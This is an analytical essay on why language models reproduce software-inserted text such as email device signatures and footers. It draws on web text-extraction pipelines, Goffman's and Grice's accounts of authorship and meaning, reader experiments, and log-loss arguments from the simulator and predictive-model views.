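# When language models emit boilerplate: misattribution, or faithful modelling of how documents are produced

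## Software-inserted text and how it reaches a language model

Software-inserted text is text that a program adds to a document and the writer does not type. For example, when a woman emails from her phone that she will be ten minutes late, the phone adds the line "Sent from my iPhone". Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes this signature as text that appears automatically at the bottom of every email, with a setting to change it. iDownloadBlog's *How to delete or replace “Sent from my iPhone or iPad” signature* gives the matching defaults for the iPad and the Apple Watch. According to Lubin's *Why you should turn off your mobile email signature*, the line began as an excuse for the brevity and typos of mobile email, and it also advertises Apple.

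Suppose someone asks a language model to write a short email, and the model ends it with "Sent from my iPhone", although no phone was involved. On the misattribution reading, the model treats software-inserted text as the writer's own act, as though people typed the name of their device at the end of their emails. On the faithful-modelling reading, the model correctly predicts the output of the whole production process, which includes everything that shapes a training document: the writer, the mail client or publishing system, the page template, and the programs that later collect and clean the text. On the more deflationary stored-template reading, the model reproduces a frequent string and represents nothing about who or what wrote it.

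### Next-token prediction, base models and assistants

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability of each possible next token, p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}). Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that comes next at each position in a large body of text. The penalty at each position is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. To produce text, a program draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it and repeats.

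The probability of a whole line is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For the phone signature, most of these are close to 1, since few continuations are common after "Sent from my". The line's probability therefore depends mostly on whether the model produces "Sent" or ends the email. Training does not distinguish typed tokens from inserted ones, so a token in the signature counts as much as a token in the message.

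A base model has had only this training, and by default it continues documents. An assistant is a base model trained further to answer users in a consistent role. Further training can make a habit rarer without removing it. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that this is true of the em dash: the tendency comes from the training data, and later training determines how strongly it shows. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still produced 9.10 em dashes per 1,000 words when explicitly instructed to suppress them. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the paper notes that providers also differ in data curation and tokenizer design. But it is enough reason not to conclude that a base model never learned the footer just because the assistant built from it writes emails without one.

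### One page, from writer to tokens

When a reporter types a story about a bridge closure into a publishing system, for example, the system adds her byline, a date and perhaps the time of the last update. The site's template then surrounds the story with a menu, share buttons, a cookie notice, links to other stories and a copyright line whose year a program fills in. In the resulting HTML file, tags labelled with names such as "nav" or "entry-content" enclose the different parts. At this stage, a person who knows the site could still work out where most of the words came from.

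A crawler, a program that downloads pages in bulk, fetches the file. Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, stores the raw response and also offers a version converted to text. According to *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026), the training corpora C4, RedPajama and Dolma start from the converted text, while the makers of FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC ran their own text extractors on the raw responses.

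An extractor turns HTML into plain text, discarding the tags and whatever its rules recognise as boilerplate. This removes most of the text's provenance, meaning which part of the production process each stretch of text came from. Some of this loss is avoidable. Trafilatura (Barbaresi, 2021) can return the author, date and site name as separate metadata and can write XML that preserves the page's structure, but its plain-text output keeps only minimal formatting.

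The pages are then filtered. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent pipeline in unusual detail. It drops pages from blocklisted domains, sets aside non-English pages, rejects pages that look like poor prose or repeat themselves too much, deletes single lines that match boilerplate patterns, and removes near-duplicate paragraphs. A trained classifier then picks the pages to keep. An early step deletes web addresses from running text, so a template's "Read the full story at", followed by an address, would lose the address and become a broken sentence that neither a writer nor a template produced.

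Last, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Gowtham and colleagues packed several documents into each training sequence of 2,048 tokens and put a special token between documents, the only structural mark they describe adding. Inside a document, the reporter's sentences, the byline and any share prompt that wasn't removed become one continuous run of tokens.

### Kinds of inserted text

Device signatures are the simplest kind of software-inserted text. Legal notices include copyright lines, terms of use, and the confidentiality paragraph that a company's mail server appends to staff emails. Navigation text and share prompts ("Home", "Next post", "Share this") are part of a web page's interface. The timestamp category includes dates, "posted by" lines, and counts of comments or views.

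Template prose is harder to spot because it consists of ordinary sentences that a person wrote once, with slots that a program fills in for each page. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) includes an example from a genealogy site, in which a copyright line is followed by questions about where the Irish McSweeney family came from and about its crest and coat of arms. Another example in the paper has the same questions about the English Ragsdale family.

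The remaining kind is digitisation errors. Scanning software reads "m" as "rn", or inserts a running head into the middle of a sentence. Converting pages that were never on paper causes similar errors. Li and colleagues reproduce a table of Pokémon moves in which one extractor rendered a move's power of 80 as "08080" and left image file names among the entries.

Boilerplate, meaning text that recurs across many documents with little or no change, only partly overlaps with software-inserted text. People type some boilerplate themselves, such as "Yours faithfully", while a program may insert text that never recurs, such as a timestamp. The phone signature can be a mixture, since some owners replace the default with a joke of their own, which the mail client then inserts in every email.

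### How extractors separate content from boilerplate

Extractors have no record of who wrote each piece of text, so they classify it by shape and position. Kohlschütter, Fankhauser and Nejdl (2010) tested this approach in *Boilerplate Detection using Shallow Text Features*, using 621 news pages from 408 websites. They split the pages into blocks at every HTML tag except links and had seven people mark the article text. Boilerplate made up 79% of the blocks but only 35% of the words.

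Most of the accuracy came from two features: the number of words in a block and its link density, which is the share of its words that are link text. The simplified rule classifies a block as boilerplate if its link density is above one third. Otherwise, the result also depends on the neighbouring blocks. If the previous block is not mostly links, the current block is content if it has more than 16 words, the next block has more than 15, or the previous block has more than 4. If the previous block is mostly links, the current block is content only if it has more than 40 words or the next block has more than 17. On the news pages, this rule reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.2%, with blocks weighted by length.

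Some email reaches the web through public mailing-list archives. In such an archive, the rule classifies "Sent from my iPhone" as content because the line has no links and follows a paragraph of more than four words. It classifies a short copyright line as boilerplate if the line is below a row of footer links and has nothing long after it. A program inserted both lines, but the rule treats them differently because of their positions on the page.

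Kohlschütter and colleagues also offered a model of how boilerplate comes about. It imagines an author who, at the start of each block, picks short text with probability q or long text with probability 1 − q, and who after each word stops with a fixed probability, s for short text and l for long. The probability that a block has x words is then

Pr(x) = q · s · (1 − s)^(x−1) + (1 − q) · l · (1 − l)^(x−1).

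Fitting the model to the news pages gave q = 0.76, s = 0.40 and l = 0.044, so short blocks average 2.5 words and long ones 22.9. The fit was close (an adjusted R² of 98.8%), and the share of blocks that are short, 76%, is near the 79% that the assessors had marked as boilerplate. Short blocks would then hold about 26% of the words, well under the 35% of words that were boilerplate. The model is rough, but the gap suggests that a fair amount of boilerplate is in long blocks, which a rule based on length will tend to keep.

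This model has one author, who chooses between writing full sentences and writing navigational elements, and it leaves out the template. It fits the word counts despite that omission. This bears on the dispute about language models because a model can evidently match the statistics of web pages very well while attributing text inserted by software to the person who wrote the article.

Later extractors refine the same approach. jusText scores blocks on length, link density and the frequency of stop words (very common words such as "the", which menus tend to lack). Trafilatura first removes parts of the page whose names suggest boilerplate, such as "nav", then looks for the parts that publishing systems usually label as the entry, and falls back on other extractors when the result looks faulty. Resiliparse applies simple rules to tags for speed.

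Li and colleagues, from Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington, ran Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText on the same Common Crawl pages and put each output through the same filters. Of the pages that survived, 61% survived with only one extractor. Pooling the three sets gave up to 71% more tokens than the standard pipeline, or 58% more after another round of deduplication. The choice of extractor made little difference on standard benchmarks. Over three small training runs each, Resiliparse averaged 28.3 and Trafilatura 28.6, with a spread of about one point. On questions about tables, however, models trained with table-rich pages scored 11.9 when Resiliparse had extracted those pages, 3.7 with Trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText, which generally deletes tables.

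None of these figures measures how much boilerplate stayed in. Gowtham and colleagues come a little closer, reporting that Resiliparse recovered 54.6 billion English tokens from the same 10,000 archive files that yielded 35.5 billion with Trafilatura. The difference must include both article text and menus and footers, in unknown proportions. Which inserted lines a model has seen therefore depends on the extractor, so "trained on the web" is too loose a description to settle the question. Corpus builders have tended to choose an extractor for its speed or token yield.

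### Line filters and what they miss

After extraction, FLUX checks the remaining text line by line against eleven rules. The rules delete lines of fewer than two words, lines mostly in capitals, lines of digits, counters such as "300 likes", short lines with stock phrases such as "Read more", fragments of code, menu trails, cookie notices, social-media prompts, form labels, and lines containing only a date or time. The table shows the results of applying the rules, as published, to an invented or typical line of each kind.

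| Kind | Line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Device signature | Sent from my iPhone | stays |
| Legal notice | Copyright 2014 Example Media. All rights reserved. | stays |
| Navigation | Home > News > Local | deleted as a menu trail |
| Share prompt | Share this with your friends | deleted for its opening words |
| Share prompt | Liked this story? Tell a friend. | stays |
| Timestamp | 14/03/2014 | deleted as a bare date |
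| Timestamp | Posted on 14 March 2014 by admin | stays |
| Template prose | What is the Irish McSweeney family crest and coat of arms? | stays |
| Digitisation error | The rnayor closed the bridge on Friday. | stays |

The paper gives only examples for some of the rules, so the lists in the actual code may catch more than this. Still, the rules are good at catching text left over from page layout and poor at catching inserted text written as sentences.

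The removal counts support this. On 10,000 archive files, line cleaning deleted about 1.36 billion tokens. The two crudest rules, on very short lines and on capitals, removed over two thirds of them. The rules aimed at cookie notices, menus, social prompts, counters and dates together removed about 12%. These counts deserve some caution, because subtracting the removals listed in the published table from the input leaves about 47 billion tokens, but the table gives the final corpus as 37.6 billion.

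A further check then drops any page that has lost more than 5% of its words to line cleaning. This removed 6.5 million pages and left 37.9 million. The check counts only boilerplate that the rules recognised, so it may drop a page with a long cookie notice but leave one with an equally long confidentiality paragraph unchanged.

Deduplication should catch much of the rest, since boilerplate repeats. FLUX breaks each paragraph into overlapping runs of tokens and discards the paragraph if more than 80% of those runs have appeared before. A fixed legal notice of some length should therefore be discarded the second time it appears. Template prose can escape this filter. In the genealogy passage, nine words separate one use of the surname from the next, so every run of ten words in that stretch includes the surname. A new surname makes all of those runs new.

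Studies of trained models confirm that such text reaches them. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, a model still completed the McSweeney questions correctly after the researchers had filtered exact matches out of its training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested models on books published after their training cutoff. The researchers could not extract any text unique to those books, but they did extract boilerplate found in two of them. The models can only have learned this boilerplate from other documents.

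## Authored and inserted text, and the claim that models confuse them

Accusing a model of misattribution assumes that there is a fact about who authored the text. The authorship of the phone signature is less clear than it looks. Apple wrote the line and the phone added it, but the sender could have changed the setting, and she may be glad of the line when her email has typos. Some recipients even take it as her apology. One has to say what the correct attribution would be before asking whether a model gets it wrong.

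### Animator, author and principal

The sociologist Erving Goffman's essay "Footing", in *Forms of Talk* (1981), divides the ordinary notion of a speaker into three roles. The animator produces the sounds. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who answers for them. Different people often fill these roles, though talk of "the speaker" usually assumes that one person fills all three. Goodwin's *Participation* (2004) gives the example of a press secretary who speaks words that a speech writer wrote and for which a head of state is responsible.

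The roles carry over to writing if the animator is whatever places the words in the document. For an iPhone's default email signature, the mail app is the animator and Apple is the author. The principal is harder to identify, because Apple does not vouch for any particular email, and a sender who has never noticed the signature takes no position by including it. Perhaps the signature, like a date stamp, has no principal.

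The word "my" complicates matters because it refers to the sender. Goffman distinguishes the person who utters a sentence from the figure that "I" stands for in it. When a parent talks for a baby in a lisping voice, "I" is the baby, although the parent is speaking. Similarly, someone at Apple wrote the company's line in the first person for customers they would never meet, and each customer becomes the figure in the sentence without having uttered it.

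### A sign of the device, or something the sender says

In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished natural meaning, such as that of spots that mean measles, from non-natural meaning, such as that of a remark. He gave several tests for telling them apart. A natural sign cannot mean something false. If the patient does not have measles, the spots did not mean measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus, however, mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken. Nor can one put what a natural sign means in quotation marks, since spots do not mean "he has measles". Finally, one can restate natural meaning as a relation between facts, as in "the fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles".

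According to a summary by the publisher John Benjamins, a person non-naturally means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention.

The phone signature seems to fit both descriptions. We can say that the fact that the line was there meant that the email came from an iPhone, as people do of spots. We can also say that the line meant "this email came from an iPhone", as people do of sentences. *Natural Meaning for Natural Language* argues that the boundary between natural signs and language is at least blurred, based on instruments that display information in words. A printer that displays "Out of paper" is such an instrument, and so is a phone that adds its own name to an email.

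The test of falsity is more useful here. Electronic Design's *This post not sent from my smartphone* reports that Bianca Bosker, an editor at The Huffington Post, has more than once typed "Sent from my iPhone" at the end of an email she wrote on her MacBook. Her line could not be a natural sign of an iPhone, because she wasn't using one, and it told her reader something untrue. In an email from someone who has never opened the settings, the same line is a fairly reliable trace of the device, and the sender means nothing by it.

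### Hard cases

Many uses fall between these two. The table assigns Goffman's roles in six cases. Some entries are debatable, particularly in the last column.

| Case | Chose the words | Places them in the text | Stands behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default line, never noticed | Apple | mail app | perhaps nobody |
| Default line, kept as an excuse for typos | Apple | mail app | sender |
| Default line, typed by hand on a laptop | Apple, copied by the sender | sender | sender |
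| Signature the user has reworded | sender, once | mail app | sender |
| Confidentiality notice | company's lawyer | mail server | company |
| Hyphen that software turns into a dash | whoever wrote the rule | software | writer, if she lets it stand |

Rob Ashton, who trains people in business writing, describes moving from one of these cases towards another in Writing Skills' *Why you should always include 'sent from my iPhone'*. A software update had restored the default line to his phone. He meant to customise it but still had not two weeks later, and he was starting to wonder whether the line might make readers more forgiving of his typos. If he then kept it for that reason, he became its principal without changing a character of his emails. Sidnell's *Reframing Footing* discusses a proposal by the anthropologist Paul Kockelman to extend Goffman's roles from speech to all human action.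 On that view, leaving a setting alone could be something a person does and answers for. But neither a recipient nor a model can tell from the email whether the sender left it alone on purpose.

Text that software inserts can still be the writer's own, as a reworded email signature shows. Tom's Guide's *Why ‘Sent From My iPhone’ is Cool Again* describes replacing the default signature with "Sent via mobile", which its writer found even then a little pretentious. The phone adds those words to each email, but it would be odd to say that the user means nothing by them. If a joke signature appears beneath a message of condolence, the recipient can fairly complain to the sender, even if the sender had forgotten the signature was there.

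Suppose an employee emails a colleague about lunch, and the company's server adds a confidentiality notice written by a lawyer. The lawyer is the notice's author, the company is its principal and the server is its animator. This matches Goodwin's example of the speech writer, the head of state and the press secretary, except that the email also involves the employee, who has none of these roles even though the notice appears under her name. The notice has non-natural meaning because the company intends recipients to understand it as a warning, although nobody intended it to convey anything about this particular lunch.

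Such notices can still affect what readers believe about the sender. *Deceit and Deception*, a study of phishing, reports from interviews that legal disclaimers, copyright notices and small print increased people's confidence in what they were looking at. Those readers apparently took the notices as signs of a genuine organisation, which gives fraudsters a reason to copy them.

With the dash, the software changes punctuation inside a sentence that a person wrote. Willison (2026), a programmer, says people occasionally accuse him of using language models to write his blog. The blog's code has replaced hyphens between spaces with em dashes since at least 2015. His accusers took the dashes as a natural sign of machine writing, but by Grice's test they never had that meaning. Willison wrote the replacement rule himself, so his case is closer to the reworded signature than to autocorrect on a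 phone, where the manufacturer supplies the rule and the writer may not notice its effects.

These cases narrow the claim that language models confuse authored and inserted text. A model clearly misattributes words when it treats a writer as having chosen them, inserted them or relied on them, and she did none of these things. But if she kept an inserted line as an excuse, the model is right at least to treat it as her statement. A corpus of emails will contain both kinds of sender, and the text does not show how many there are of each.

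### How recipients read device signatures

Human readers face a similar problem, although most have used a phone and know what it adds to an email. In 2012, Caleb Carr and Chad Stefaniak published an experiment on how the phone signature affects a sender's reputation. According to Writing Skills, they showed each of 111 people one of four versions of an email supposedly from a human resources director. The email was written with or without errors, and it ended with either "Sent from my iPhone" or just the sender's name and organisation. Ashton counted at least 12 mistakes in the faulty version, including missing apostrophes and wrong capitals in the employer's name.

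Student participants rated the sender's credibility and competence and the employer's prestige. The errors lowered all three ratings, but the phone signature reduced the damage. In the error-free email, the signature made little difference to credibility, according to a summary by the journalist Clive Thompson quoted in Electronic Design.

Carr and Stefaniak based their predictions on warranting theory, which holds that readers give more weight to cues that the sender cannot easily manipulate. The phone signature was such a cue because many owners did not know how to change it. So the line carried weight partly because the sender had not written it, which is close to Grice's natural meaning. They also foresaw that less scrupulous professionals might set up a computer's mail program to imitate a phone. If that became common, the line would be no better evidence than the sender's own statement.

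A larger experiment from the same year did not find that the line "Sent from my iPhone" excused mistakes. Morgan (2012), in *Attributions in Mobile Computer-Mediated Communication*, recruited 239 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They read an exchange between two colleagues who had never met and rated the one who replied. His reply was 7 or 37 words long and either correct or misspelled, with one error in the misspelled short version and five in the long one. Half of the replies ended with the iPhone line.

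Participants noticed the line and sensibly inferred that the sender found typing less easy, rating his ease of typing at 3.16 on a five-point scale with the line and 3.38 without it. Overall, they did not infer that he had more demands on his attention. People with little smartphone experience tended to infer this, while experienced users, if anything, inferred the opposite.

Misspellings lowered the sender's ratings for intelligence and conscientiousness by about as much with the line as without it. A very short reply made him seem less agreeable and less extraverted, and the line did not significantly reduce those effects either. Morgan suggests that the line may be too implicit, and that an explicit request to excuse typos might work better.

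In *Reviews via Mobile*, Lim and Maslowska (2022) tested a label that readers could hardly mistake for the writer's own words. Their 178 participants read a 79-word restaurant review in Tripadvisor's format. Half of the reviews had a phone icon and the words "via mobile" beside the star rating, and half contained eight typos. Participants then rated the reviewer's effort on a seven-point scale. The table gives the average ratings from this study alongside Morgan's.

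| Rating | Clean text, no device line | Errors, no device line | Clean text, device line | Errors, device line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, out of 5 (Morgan) | 3.57 | 3.25 | 3.58 | 3.17 |
| Conscientiousness, out of 5 (Morgan) | 3.63 | 3.16 | 3.58 | 3.05 |
| Effort, out of 7 (Lim and Maslowska) | 5.45 | 3.77 | 4.83 | 4.04 |

In the clean review, the mobile label lowered perceived effort by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.017). In the review with typos, perceived effort was slightly higher with the label, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.346). Lower perceived effort went with lower ratings of the review's usefulness and a less favourable attitude to the restaurant. An earlier study by Grewal and Stephen had found that a mobile label increased perceived effort. Lim and Maslowska suggest that readers once gave reviewers credit for typing on a small keyboard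 but now associate phones with divided attention.

The experiments produced conflicting results on whether a device line excuses mistakes. They differ in the kind of sender, the number and type of errors, and the traits participants rated, and several of these differences may contribute to the conflict. Morgan's sample was more than twice as large as Carr and Stefaniak's and had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The advice to keep the line as protection against typos therefore seems stronger than the evidence supports.

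Readers draw conclusions about a writer from text she did not write, and they can be right to do so. This result matters more for the question about models. A person may know that the website added "via mobile" and still infer that the reviewer was in a hurry. Neither Morgan nor Lim and Maslowska asked participants who had added the line, so their results do not show misattribution.

Readers sometimes attribute inserted text to the sender. The Dish's *Communicating With Caveats* (2013) welcomes the phone signature as "a caveat of sorts" and paraphrases it in the first person, as if the sender were explaining that the keyboard is tiny and the reply may be abrupt. If the sender never noticed the signature, the paraphrase credits her with an apology she did not make. But the paraphrase may be only a manner of speaking, and the same would be true if a language model produced it.

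### The misattribution reading, premise by premise

The misattribution reading has no standard statement, but one can set it out as an argument:

1. Training text carries no marks of provenance.
2. Most of that text has a human writer.
3. Treating each document as one writer's act is an economical way to predict it.
4. A model trained on such text therefore learns inserted lines as habits of writers.
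5. When the model emits such a line, it shows that it has learned this.

The premise about provenance marks is nearly true of pipelines such as FLUX, but a corpus can contain evidence of provenance without marks of it. Some of that evidence is in the form of the text. An untouched phone signature, for example, comes last and its wording never varies. Many web pages also explain who inserts the line. Apple's user guide does so, and Ashton found a forum thread with 35 responses and a Guardian article with 590 comments on whether to keep it. A model trained on the web was probably trained on pages like these.

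A defender of the reading can reply that these explanations and the emails are in different documents. Training may teach a model to continue explanations of mail settings correctly, and separately teach it to continue emails, without guaranteeing that it uses the explanations when predicting an email. This seems right, but it leaves the premise weaker than it first appears, because the lack of marks makes confusion possible without making it likely.

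The premise that most text has a human writer is true in one sense. Even on the unextracted news pages that Kohlschütter and colleagues studied, most of the words were article text. The objection is that "has a writer" conflates Goffman's roles. A confidentiality notice also has a writer, the lawyer who drafted it. Many web pages, such as forum threads, have several writers, and a person may quote or recite someone else's words. The premise therefore supports the expectation that somebody chose the words, which is correct even for most boilerplate. The misattribution reading requires the stronger expectation that the person who wrote the rest of the document chose them.

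The reply is to restrict the premise to documents such as personal emails, where one person did choose nearly all the words. A model that has learned this about emails has some reason to assume that the sender also chose the last line, so the restricted premise is plausible for phone signatures. It gives much less support to the claim that models misattribute a share prompt at the foot of a news page, where a menu, a byline and other people's headlines surround the prompt.

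The claim about economy has some support from the close fit of the single-author model of web pages described earlier. But treating everything as one writer's act can also make predictions worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a woman sends half of her emails from her phone, and that the phone adds its line to all of these. A model that knows only her overall habit gives the line a probability of one half at the end of each message. Its average log loss on whether the line appears is

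−ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69.

Now suppose that 90% of her phone emails are short and 90% of her laptop emails are long. A model that uses length can give the line a probability of 0.9 after a short message and 0.1 after a long one. Its average loss is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33,

which is less than half as much. Training therefore rewards a model for picking up the consequences of which device she used.

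This does not refute the one-writer model, because the same saving is available to a model that represents her as someone who types "Sent from my iPhone" when she is in a hurry. Stronger evidence against the one-writer model is that inserted lines do not share the writer's other traits. A careless typist's email has mistakes throughout but ends with a flawless "Sent from my iPhone", including the capital P, and thousands of other careless typists' emails end with exactly the same line. A model that attributes the line to each of them needs an exception to everything else it has learned about their typing. A defender can fairly reply that people also have fixed phrases they rarely get wrong, such as "Kind regards", but typed closings vary and contain occasional slips, and with enough data a model could learn the difference.

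The step to writers' habits is the weakest part of the argument. Even if a model treats most of a document as one person's act, it may represent the last line as the output of a device, or as a frequent string with no source. Human readers make such exceptions easily. Morgan's participants evidently treated the reply as the colleague's own and still used the last line as evidence about his equipment.

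The defender's best argument here rests on the word "my", which makes misattribution an easy mistake but does not show that it happens. To understand the line, a model has to connect it to the sender, who owns the phone. A model trained only on text also has to learn about phones through text, whereas people know about them from more than reading emails. But a model can work out whose phone it is without working out who typed the sentence, just as a listener can work out that "I" means the baby without thinking that the baby is talking. The argument also does not apply to "All rights reserved" or "Share this", which contain no first-person pronoun.

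A model that correctly predicted the whole production process would also emit the line sometimes, and so would one that had only stored the string. If someone asks for an email and mentions that she is writing it on a desktop computer, a phone signature is hard to explain as accurate prediction, but a stored template could still explain it. Misattribution can therefore explain emission, but emission needs other support before it counts as evidence for misattribution in particular.

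### Four meanings of "treats as authored"

The claim that "the model treats the line as authored" could mean several things. The weakest version is that the model produces the line about as often, and in about the same places, as it would if writers typed it. A model could do this without being wrong about anything. In the example of the woman with two devices, a model of her hurry and a model of her phone give the same probabilities. Output frequency would be evidence of a mistake if the model varied the line with the writer in ways that inserted text does not vary, for example by misspelling "iPhone" more often at the end of badly typed emails.

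A stronger version of the claim is that a model internally distinguishes the writer's contribution from everything else on the page, and mistakenly represents the signature as the writer's. This is closest to what people would naturally understand by misattribution. It requires the model to represent writers as sources of text. If the model doesn't, it cannot misattribute the signature to the writer, and the claim fails.

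The claim that models confuse authored and inserted text could also be about what a model says when asked. If asked who wrote the last line of an email, a model might answer that the sender typed it. That would be false where software clearly inserted the line, but the answer might reflect how people ordinarily talk about emails, loosely calling everything under the sender's name "what she wrote". A correct answer wouldn't settle the question either, because the model could have learned from pages about mail settings that phones add the line, and still treat it as the sender's when continuing an email.

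Finally, the model might use the line to infer the writer's traits. The reader studies are a useful warning against treating this as a mistake, because inserted text is often good evidence about a person. An iPhone signature suggests that the sender owns one and may have been away from her desk. The standard form at the foot of a blog post can identify the blogger, although he did not type it into that post.

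Misattribution would mean drawing a conclusion that holds only if the writer chose the words. For example, an untouched phone signature doesn't show that the sender is boastful about her phone or considerate enough to apologise for typos. A template's copyright line doesn't show that a reporter is anxious about her rights, and a dash inserted by software doesn't show that a blogger likes dashes. This definition is fairly exact and doesn't depend on what the model says about itself. It also allows for mixed cases. A model might correctly answer that the phone added the line and still describe the sender as someone who likes to mention her iPhone.

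## The claim that models predict the whole production process

The faithful-modelling reading is based on the training objective, which treats automatically inserted tokens the same way as typed ones. If one email in five in the corpus ends with a phone signature, a good predictor gives the signature a probability of about one in five, and a model that never produced it would be inaccurate. The misattribution reading assumes instead that a language model should produce only what people write.

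### The rule and the characters

This reading takes much of its vocabulary from the simulator view, which its proponents set out in 2022 after long experience with the base model GPT-3. On this view, a model generating text resembles a law of motion. The text so far is the current state, and each new token advances it by one step. The text may describe people with plans, opinions and bad spelling. Proponents call these people simulacra and the model a simulator, and they insist that the two have different properties. Similarly, the laws of physics govern everything a student does in an exam, but a failing grade reflects the student's knowledge rather than a property of those laws.

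The distinction answers the complaint that a language model has no phone, because the phone signature is about the sender in the email, who may well have one. The distinction also makes it harder to conclude from one output that a model has misattributed the signature. A generated character might claim to have typed it, and with a different prompt another character might complain that her phone keeps adding it. Each claim belongs to the character who makes it, so evidence about the model would have to be a pattern that holds across many such characters.

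Simulacra need not be people. A simulated street contains weather and parked cars, and generated text can likewise depend on things other than what the people in it do. The standard example is the year in a timestamp. To continue "Posted on 14 March 20", a model has to estimate when the page went up, and the blogger's wishes and opinions help little except as clues to the date. On the simulator view, predicting the year means reporting a fact about the world, not simulating an agent's act. A phone signature could be similar, with the mail app as much a part of the simulated scene as the sender. The view allows for this but leaves open whether any actual model has learned to treat the signature that way.

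### Training data as a camera

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea from the page to the process that collected it. The paper starts from a thought experiment by Christiano and others, in which a model predicts what a security camera will show in a vault containing a diamond. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the picture may look the same as if the diamond were still there, so the prediction may not reveal the theft. To predict well, the model has to account for the camera as well as the vault, since anything that affects the camera can affect the picture.

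They argue that a language model's equivalent of a camera is the whole procedure that produced the training data. This procedure runs from the world to text on the internet, and then through scraping and filtering to tokens. The extractors and line filters of a pipeline such as FLUX are therefore part of what the model has to predict.

However, software falls on both sides of the boundary between world and camera. A phone adds its signature in the world, before any crawler arrives, whereas an extractor is part of the camera. A model could therefore predict very accurately what extractors delete and still treat the signature as something the sender typed. The camera account gives good reason to expect models to predict software's output, but less reason to expect them to represent which output came from software.

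Dates show how the production process affects a model's predictions. Hubinger and colleagues point out that tokens have no strict chronological order, so the model has to estimate when the data was collected. A news page, for example, may have one year beside the byline and another in the copyright line. The byline's year depends on when the reporter filed the story. If the template fills in the current year whenever someone requests the page, the copyright year depends on when the crawler fetched it. A story from 2014 may then end with "Copyright 2021". A model that copied the byline's year into the footer would often be wrong, and training would penalise each error. The model might learn to estimate the date of the crawl, or it might learn only that footers tend to have later years than bylines, which would bring most of the same benefit.

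The camera also limits what a prompt can establish. Hubinger and colleagues treat a prompt as an observation, from which a model can infer what sort of situation probably produced it. An article with "New York Times" written above it may not have appeared on the newspaper's website, and even if the training data included web addresses, some could be wrong or fake. Similarly, an email that ends with "Sent from my iPhone" may not have come from one, since a few people type the line on a laptop, as Bosker did.

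They also reject the idea that a capable model simulates only one actor at a time, such as the text's author. What people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a model has to represent those surroundings to predict the writing. They expect it to represent the writer's immediate environment in more detail than distant matters, because more detail about the latter improves few predictions.

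This seems a good objection to the crude picture of a writer in isolation, but it is weaker against the misattribution reading. A model might represent the sender's train, her deadline and her phone, use all of them to predict her email, and still treat the last line as hers. The argument does not require the model to represent the phone as a source of text. Hubinger and colleagues also include a loose collection of heuristics among the things a language model might turn out to be, and they say only that current models plausibly fit the predictive account.

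### Why log loss rewards emission

One can show that a good predictor emits inserted text without assuming anything about its internals. Suppose that 40% of the emails in a corpus come from phones and that half of those keep the default signature. Then 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the emails end with it. (The figures are invented, and for simplicity nobody types the line by hand.) At the end of a message, the model gives the signature some probability q. If the true share is p, the average log loss at that point is

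L(q) = −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q).

Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, each of which is about 0.69 of the natural units in the earlier example of the woman with two devices. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q),

which holds only when q = p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probability equals the actual share. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. With p at 20%, the losses are as follows.

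| Probability given to the signature | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 |
| 1% | 1.34 |
| 10% | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

A model that predicted only what people type would give the signature a very low probability. If it gave 1%, its expected loss on the signature would be 1.34 bits per email, compared with 0.72 if it gave 20%. The extra 0.62 bits are a small part of the total loss on an email, but they recur with every email, and the loss grows without limit as the assigned probability q approaches zero. Training therefore pushes the model towards emitting the signature, and a model that has learned the right probability will end about a fifth of its emails with it.

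This pressure weakens as the model's estimate improves, though. Raising the predicted probability from 1% to 10% reduces the loss by more than half a bit, while raising it from 10% to 20% reduces it by only 0.06 bits. A real model has limited capacity and many other things to learn, so it will probably learn the frequencies of common inserted lines only approximately.

The share p is also measured in the corpus after cleaning. If a filter kept every email but deleted the signature from three quarters of those that had it, the best probability would fall to 5%, however many people owned iPhones. A model whose probability reflected phone ownership but not the filter would have a higher loss than one whose probability matched the filtered corpus.

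### Weak and strong forms

The derivation supports the weak form of the faithful-modelling reading, which says that a model produces text, including inserted text, with the same frequencies as the corpus. The strong form adds the claim that the model internally separates the writer's contribution from the software's and predicts the signature as part of the software's.

The weak form is compatible with misattribution. One model might arrive at 20% by combining a 40% chance that the email came from a phone with a 50% chance that the phone kept its default signature. Another might represent a fifth of senders as people who like to type "Sent from my iPhone". The second model is wrong about how the signature gets into emails, but both have a loss of 0.72 bits, so training on these emails wouldn't favor either. A model that stored the signature as a template and produced it a fifth of the time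 would have the same loss.

A defender of the strong form can reply that matching an overall rate of 20% is too easy a test. The share of emails with the signature varies with their length, formatting, typos and much else. No model can store a separate rate for every possible email, so it has to find a pattern that covers them all. The device is an obvious candidate, because it helps explain the brevity, the typos and the signature together. On this argument, a model that matched the corpus in enough different contexts would have to represent something close to the real production process.

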